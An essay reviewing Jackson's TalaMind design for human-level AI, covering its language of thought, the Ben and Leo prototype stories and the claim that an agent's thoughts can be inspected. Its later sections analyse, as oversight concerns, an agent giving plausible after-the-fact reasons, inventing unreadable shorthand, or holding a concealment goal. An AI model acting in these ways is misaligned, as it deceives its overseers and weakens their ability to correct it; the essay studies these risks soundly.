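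A construction pairs a pattern of words with a meaning, which may not follow from the separate words. Under one rule in the demonstration, Ben asks Leo for grain by telling him to "turn over some to me for experiments", but Leo's rule for handling requests applies when someone asks him to "give" something. An agent that matched only words would miss the connection, or might take "turn over" literally and flip the grain. A construction that pairs "turn over Y to Z" with the meaning of "give Y to Z" would solve the problem. The example also shows that much of an agent's understanding would depend on a large stock of constructions.

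Mental spaces allow an agent to keep different situations apart. In *Meaning construction*, a chapter of the textbook that Jackson cites, Evans and Green (2006) describe sentences as partial instructions for building these linked spaces. To understand "When she was a girl, the woman with white hair was blonde," a listener needs one space for the present, in which the woman has white hair, and another for her childhood, in which she is blonde. A link between the two identifies the woman with the girl, so the sentence isn't a contradiction. McCarthy's contexts serve a similar purpose in logic, so separating situations this way doesn't require a natural language of thought.

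The usual example of a conceptual blend is a riddle about a monk who walks up a mountain path one day and down the same path another day, each time from dawn to sunset. Is there a place on the path that he reaches at the same time of day on both journeys? There is, which is easy to see if we imagine one monk going up and another coming down on the same day, because they must meet. The two journeys are the input spaces. A generic space contains what they have in common, a person travelling along a path during a day, and the blend contains the meeting.

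The hard part for a machine is choosing what to put in the blend. We solve the monk riddle by keeping the path and the times of day but dropping the dates and the fact that there is only one monk. In the demonstration, Jackson handles a simpler case. If X resembles something edible and an agent wants to know whether X is edible too, the agent imagines an analogy between them that focuses on food. Its goal therefore determines which features to carry over. This makes sense when the goal points directly to the relevant features, but the goal of solving the monk riddle doesn't indicate that the dates should be dropped.

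Neural networks may not need explicit machinery of this kind. In *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models*, Lynn (2026) observes that language models produce blends that seem natural, and asks whether they do so by a mechanism similar to that of people, whose blending is related to having bodies. If bodily experience is important to human blending, a Tala agent would probably need its lower levels to help it blend as people do.

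### Imagining what others will do

Jackson uses the term nested conceptual simulation for an agent's processing of hypothetical scenarios, which can branch where events might go differently. A scenario can include models of what other agents believe and want, so the agent can work out what they might do.

If Ben is wondering whether to ask Leo for more grain, he can imagine one scenario in which he asks and another in which he doesn't. In the first, he uses what he knows of Leo's goals to imagine whether Leo will agree. The simulated Leo may in turn imagine what Ben will do with the grain, so that one simulation is nested inside another. In the demonstration's farmer's dilemma story, the two agents reason about each other in this way, which Jackson regards as a form of theory of mind.

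The agent must not confuse what it imagines with what is true. Jackson explains that the architecture handles this by allowing goals to apply only within a particular context, so if Ben imagines Leo wanting to keep the grain, Ben doesn't start wanting that himself. A larger difficulty is the number of possible scenarios. Three choices at each of ten points produce 59,049 branches, and the agent has to decide which few deserve attention. Jackson suggests that the agent could control its imagination by reasoning about goals to judge whether a line of thought is worth pursuing, but this again depends on how good its concepts are for making such judgments.

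An agent can also have a conversation within its own mind. Minsky popularised the phrase "society of mind" for the idea that a mind consists of many simpler agents. Jackson uses the phrase more broadly, in a sense closer to Jon Doyle's 1983 description of a system of several agents that communicate internally in a language of thought. In the TalaMind prototype, each agent has subagents that exchange Tala expressions, which Jackson compares to a person's inner speech. One subagent might propose that Ben taste the grain, and another might object that the last lot made him ill.

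The three hypotheses don't require this arrangement, although Jackson finds it a natural fit. It gives Tala a second use, as a common language for the parts of a mind. Inner speech in people doesn't show whether a machine that talks to itself would reason better than one with a single process.

### Comparison with the Standard Model of the Mind

Jackson's 2017 paper compares TalaMind with the Standard Model of the Mind, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed as a step toward agreement on the structure of human-like minds. The model grew out of a 2013 symposium, and they concentrated on three existing cognitive architectures, ACT-R, Sigma and Soar. A cognitive architecture is a design for the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memories and the connections between them. Jackson also reports Rosenbloom's private answers to his questions about the model.

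The clearest difference is in self-programming. The Standard Model has a declarative memory for facts and a procedural memory for rules about what to do. Procedural memory has no direct access to itself, so one procedure can't edit another as Ben's revision rule did. Rosenbloom replied that this may not rule out self-programming. A system could describe a procedure in working memory, which holds its current thoughts, then reason about the description and create a new procedure from it. He thought Soar and ACT-R might already have done this.

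If Rosenbloom is right, both designs can reach the same result, and TalaMind's advantage is mainly convenience. Its agent can already read the procedure, whereas a Standard Model system first needs a description of it.

The Standard Model does not include reflection, a system's ability to observe and reason about its own processing, because, as Rosenbloom explained, the researchers had not reached a consensus on it. The model therefore permits the kind of artificial consciousness that Jackson wants but does not directly address it. Jackson argues that scientists may not agree that a machine has a human-level mind without some such consciousness. He may well be right, but the omission doesn't show that the researchers consider reflection unimportant, since the model includes only what they agree on.

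Rosenbloom answered that the Standard Model might need additional mechanisms for theory of mind, but that this was not yet clear. The three existing architectures might support it without any special mechanism. Jackson's design doesn't seem to need a dedicated part for it either, since it relies on hypothetical contexts that the agent also uses for other purposes. Rosenbloom was more doubtful about the society of mind. He said there was no consensus that it was a useful way to build general AI systems, and that whether the Standard Model could support one would depend on how much its procedural memory can do in parallel.

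Jackson makes a stronger criticism of how the Standard Model learns. Its basic forms of learning are acquiring facts, adjusting data about those facts, combining rules, and reinforcement learning, which changes how likely the system is to choose an action based on the results. Jackson thinks this fixed set clearly would not support higher-level learning. But in the Standard Model, more complex learning is supposed to come from combinations of these simple forms, so Jackson would have to show that no combination is enough. Rosenbloom's account of self-programming is a possible counterexample to Jackson's claim.

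Jackson's design also lacks a feature of the Standard Model, which stores with each fact a record of how recently and how often the system has used it. This record can help the system retrieve the right fact. Jackson says that his thesis doesn't discuss such data, although Tala could accommodate it. A prototype with a few dozen concepts can do without it, but an agent with as many concepts as English has word senses would need some way to decide which to consider first.

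## The demonstration system and the claim that its thoughts can be inspected

To demonstrate Tala agents, Jackson built a prototype for his thesis that runs two of them, Ben and Leo, in a simulated environment. Each has its own conceptual framework and processes, and they interact by exchanging Tala structures and performing actions that Tala structures describe. A routine called FlatEnglish turns the structures into English sentences, so a viewer sees a story about what Ben and Leo do, notice and think.

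The program generates the story as it runs. Jackson explains that the plot depends on the agents' initial concepts, their first perceptions, and how their executable concepts turn perceptions into goals and actions, which lead to new perceptions. But he wrote all the concepts in advance, so to judge a story we need to know how much of its ending he had already written into them.

### The discovery of bread

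In the first story, Ben works out how to make grain into food. Jackson prints fifteen of the Tala sentences that deal with goals in this story: six goals, two things Leo knows about getting help, and seven if-then rules. In outline, they lead to bread as follows:

1. Leo has more grain than he needs and wants Ben to make it edible. He knows that if he can't do something himself he could want someone else to do it, and that he should then ask them.
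2. Ben wants to know whether people can eat grain and how he could make it into food for them. He also wants to examine it and experiment with it.
3. Because Ben wants to experiment with grain, he asks Leo for some. Leo's rule is to hand over what someone asks for if he has a surplus and wants that person to make it edible, so he gives Ben the grain.
4. Ben examines the grain. It resembles something he knows to be edible, so he imagines an analogy between the two that focuses on food for people.
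5. Another rule applies if Ben must remove some part of the grain before anyone can eat it. He then imagines an analogy that focuses on removing that part. If the familiar food were a nut, for instance, he might compare the husk of the grain with the nut's shell.
6. Ben experiments. If he needs more grain he asks again, and Leo has a separate rule for requests of this kind.
7. Ben arrives at a process for making bread. He thinks that people might prefer thick, soft bread to flat bread, asks himself how he could make it, and works out a change to the process.

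Some of these rules contain much more of the discovery than others. The rule in step 4 is fairly general. FlatEnglish prints it as a rule about eating, but Jackson notes that its logic covers any action an agent can perform on one thing and wants to perform on another. An agent that burned wood could use the same rule to wonder whether it could burn peat.

The rule in step 7 is much more specific. It contains the idea that people might like a flat food better if it were thick and soft, which is most of the insight needed at that step. The goal of making thick, soft bread is also one of the fifteen sentences Jackson wrote beforehand. Ben still has to work out how to change his process, but he did not come up with the reason for changing it.

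A program can follow prewritten rules and still surprise the person who wrote them. Programmers wrote every rule in the early chess programs, and some of those programs could beat them. But the rules also need to work in cases their author didn't have in mind, and the story gives little evidence about whether they would. Choosing an analogy is easy with one strange food and one familiar food. In a larger world, grain also resembles gravel and glass beads, and some poisonous mushrooms look very similar to edible ones. The rule only requires Ben to imagine an analogy, so he could test it before serving the food, but he would need some way to decide which resemblances were worth testing and how to test them safely.

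The story also makes natural language understanding easier than it would normally be. Ben and Leo exchange Tala structures, so neither has to parse an English sentence before responding. Leo still has to interpret "turn over some to me" as a request to give, but if a person spoke to him in English, he would also have to translate the words into Tala.

### The farmer's dilemma

In the other story, which Jackson uses to illustrate nested conceptual simulation, Ben and Leo each imagine what the other may think and do. The name "farmer's dilemma" usually refers to a problem that goes back to David Hume, in which two neighbours need each other's help with the harvest but their crops ripen at different times. Suppose that Ben's crop is ready today and Leo's will be ready next week. (These details follow Hume's problem, not Jackson's script.)

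Leo imagines helping Ben today. Within that scenario, he imagines Ben a week later, with a full barn and nothing to gain from another day's work, and expects him to stay at home. So Leo doesn't help today, Ben doesn't help next week, and both lose part of their crops. But if Leo believed that Ben would want help again next year, the same simulation would end with Ben turning up to work, and Leo would have a reason to help him now.

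The prototype shows that a Tala agent can hold a model of another agent and use it to imagine a future. It gives much weaker evidence that an agent could work out what someone else wants, since Jackson wrote the concepts of both agents. People have to infer each other's goals from words and actions, and they often infer wrongly. A harder test would give Leo a false belief about Ben, have Ben do something that contradicts it, and check whether Leo corrects the belief without a special rule for that purpose.

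### Illustration, feasibility and performance

Jackson does not claim that the prototype, or the thesis as a whole, achieves human-level AI. He wrote in 2017 that the prototype was far from ready for real-world use but illustrated the potential of the approach, and in 2021 he called the demonstration "very limited". This is a fair description of the program, but "illustrated the potential" could mean either that the prototype helps us understand the proposal or that it gives us reason to expect success, and it does the first much better.

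The prototype is useful as an illustration, because anyone who doubts that "executable concept" means something definite can look at one and watch it run. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Representation and Computation of Meaning in Natural Language* (Jackson, 2019), the Dover edition of the thesis, has sections on how the demonstration illustrates language understanding, several kinds of reasoning, higher-level learning, curiosity, imagination and consciousness. It has none on how the demonstration illustrates emotions or visualisation, which are also on Jackson's list of higher-level mentalities.

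The prototype demonstrates the fairly modest claim that a program can store structures based on English syntax, compare them with rules in the same form, act on the results and revise one of its own processes. This is good evidence against the view that English is too loose for a machine to compute with at all. The prototype doesn't show that the same methods would work with many thousands of concepts, where far more rules could apply at once and some would conflict.

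Jackson's omissions make this harder to judge. He excluded ontology (the classification of things and their relations), commonsense knowledge, spatial reasoning and visualisation from the thesis because other researchers had studied them. That is a normal way to limit a thesis, but the lack of commonsense knowledge is much more serious than the gaps in goal handling. A cook who has never seen grain can think of crushing, soaking or heating it because he knows how other hard objects respond to such treatment. Jackson could write down the few facts that Ben needs for bread. For a human-level agent, someone would have to write down an enormous number of such facts or find a way for the agent to learn them, and we can learn little from the prototype about how hard that would be for a Tala agent.

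To test how well the system performs, researchers would need a problem whose solution Jackson had not anticipated. For example, without adding new rules, they could give Ben acorns, which are too bitter to eat until someone soaks out the tannins. They could then compare how often Ben, people and language models found a way to make the acorns edible. The 2021 paper reports no tests of this kind.

In Jackson's defence, he evaluates the thesis by the plausibility of the approach. In the book's evaluation chapter, he considers the design and demonstration alongside his replies to objections, his theoretical arguments and a discussion of what is new in the approach. The prototype makes the approach slightly more plausible because it shows that the parts can work together in at least a simple case, but most of the support for human-level AI has to come from his arguments.

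### What an inspector can learn from readable thoughts

A Tala agent could be valuable even if it performed somewhat worse than a neural network, as long as people could see why it acted as it did. Jackson argues that scientists could use software tools to examine its internal sentences, word senses and contexts, whereas a huge neural network might be a black box.

The bread story is a good example of what he has in mind. Suppose an inspector wants to know why Leo gave Ben the grain. The relevant part of Leo's record would look roughly like this (the layout is not Jackson's):

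```
Percept:  Ben asks me to give grain to Ben
Goal:     I want Ben to make grain edible
Fact:     I have excess grain
Action:   give grain to Ben
```

The inspector can also check this explanation by deleting Leo's goal and running the story again. If he then keeps the grain, the goal was one of the causes of his original action. Researchers can do something similar with a neural network by changing a pattern of activity that seems to represent an idea, but they have to find the pattern first. In the prototype, each goal is already a separate item that a person can find and read.

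Even if the system's thoughts are readable, inspecting them may take a long time. Jackson's book describes the bread story in about three pages and the processing behind it in about 24 pages of an appendix. An agent with a full English vocabulary, working all day, would produce far more than anyone could check line by line. Inspectors would need to use, and trust, programs that search the record.

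The larger difficulty comes from the neural networks that Jackson wants to include. Suppose Leo gives Ben a sack of gravel and a vision network classifies it as grain. Ben's record will contain "Leo gives grain to Ben", followed by a sensible series of thoughts about food. The inspector can see that Ben believed he had grain and trace what he did as a result. But the reason for the mistake is in the network, which Tala doesn't make any easier to read.

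This problem would be manageable if neural networks only supplied percepts, because the inspector would at least know where the readable part of the explanation began. But Jackson also allows them at the archetype and linguistic levels. A network might choose which of Ben's executable concepts to run, and the record would then show the choice but not the reason for it. A network might also write the Tala sentences, and could then give a plausible reason for a decision it had reached in some other way. Language models already raise this problem, since the reasoning they write in English does not always reflect how they reach their answers.

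So the readability of a Tala agent depends on how its designer connects the levels. The agent is readable if Tala structures determine what it does and the networks only feed information into them, but much less readable if the networks make the decisions and the Tala structures describe them afterwards. Jackson's architecture permits both designs. Choosing the readable one might also mean giving up some of the ability the networks would bring, and it is hard to say how much without building both.

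The symbolic part poses a further problem. Jackson considers higher-level learning, including the invention of languages and new representations, necessary for human-level AI. An agent that could do this might invent a shorthand that suited its own thinking but that no person could follow. A designer could require the agent to keep an English translation of everything it invented, but someone would then have to check the translations. An inspector would also need a history of the agent's changes to its own executable concepts, because the concepts she read last month might no longer be in use.

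I think none of these problems removes the advantage over an agent with no readable thoughts at all.

### From readable thoughts to beneficial AI

Jackson connects readability with safety through the idea that a human-level AI should be human-like and understandable to people. He suggests that this may be important for making such an AI beneficial, citing his earlier paper *Toward Beneficial Human-Level AI... and Beyond* (Jackson, 2018). By beneficial he means good for humanity and for life in general. He thinks a beneficial AI would need to understand ethical values, rules and principles to share human goals, and would need some understanding of emotions because they affect which goals people choose.

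A language of thought could give inspectors a useful warning. If an inspector finds that an agent has the goal "I want to keep Ben from finding out", she may be able to stop the agent before it acts, whereas a test of behaviour might reveal nothing until afterwards. But somebody has to look in time, recognise that the goal is bad and have the power to intervene. Readability helps with the first two, but it doesn't give anyone the power to intervene.

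A readable goal can also leave a lot unspecified. An inspector who reads "I want people to be healthy" can't tell from that alone whether the agent would lock people indoors during flu season. She would have to look at the executable concepts that serve the goal and at how the agent decides it has achieved the goal. Jackson has good reason to want Tala to allow vague thoughts, but vagueness that is harmless in a thought about grain could be dangerous in a goal that a powerful agent acts on.

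An agent could also understand human values without sharing them, as a good con artist understands what his victims care about. Jackson asks for both, and a designer could write sentences about human welfare into an agent's initial goals. Keeping the agent committed to those goals while it revised its other concepts would be harder. Inspection could help people notice if the commitment weakened, but it would not prevent this.

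In the 2019 book, Jackson also discusses self-preservation in AI, the avoidance of "artificial slavery" and whether superintelligence is possible, and describes a role for TalaMind in making superintelligence beneficial. According to Dover's summary, human-level AI may be necessary for humanity's survival and prosperity. If so, refusing to build it would carry risks too. That would be a reason to build some kind of human-level AI, but the case for building it with Tala would still depend on whether people could understand and correct a Tala agent better than the alternatives.

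### Responses from other researchers and later work

Jackson wrote in 2017 that the approach would need the AI research community's involvement to succeed. Some researchers have engaged with it. Rosenbloom answered questions about the Standard Model, and John Laird asked Jackson to add a discussion of how that model relates to TalaMind's three levels. Tilburg University's record of Jackson's thesis lists 4,827 downloads, which suggests a fair amount of curiosity for a doctoral thesis, though we can't tell from downloads whether anyone used the ideas.

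Most responses in the 2019 online discussion that Di Maio started were about grammar. Alex Shkotin thought that Tala sentences looked like the output of Link Grammar, which describes a sentence by drawing labelled links between pairs of words. After reading more about it, Jackson said that Tala's design might already be equivalent or similar to a link grammar. John Bottoms asked how Tala compared with the slot grammars in IBM's Watson system, and Adrian Walker described his own Executable English, which lets people query databases in open vocabulary. Di Maio hoped that Jackson's work might help people move beyond narrow ideas of general AI. The responses were friendly and came from people with related interests, but none evaluated the prototype.

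Jackson has continued to develop the theory. The third edition of his textbook has 70 pages of new text, with sections on the associative, archetype and linguistic levels and on conceptual frameworks and processes, which introduce students to much of TalaMind's structure. He published papers on ambiguity in natural language in 2020 and on knowledge representation in 2021. In his 2021 paper on goals, he still used the thesis prototype as his example, and said a future version might handle related or unneeded goals automatically.
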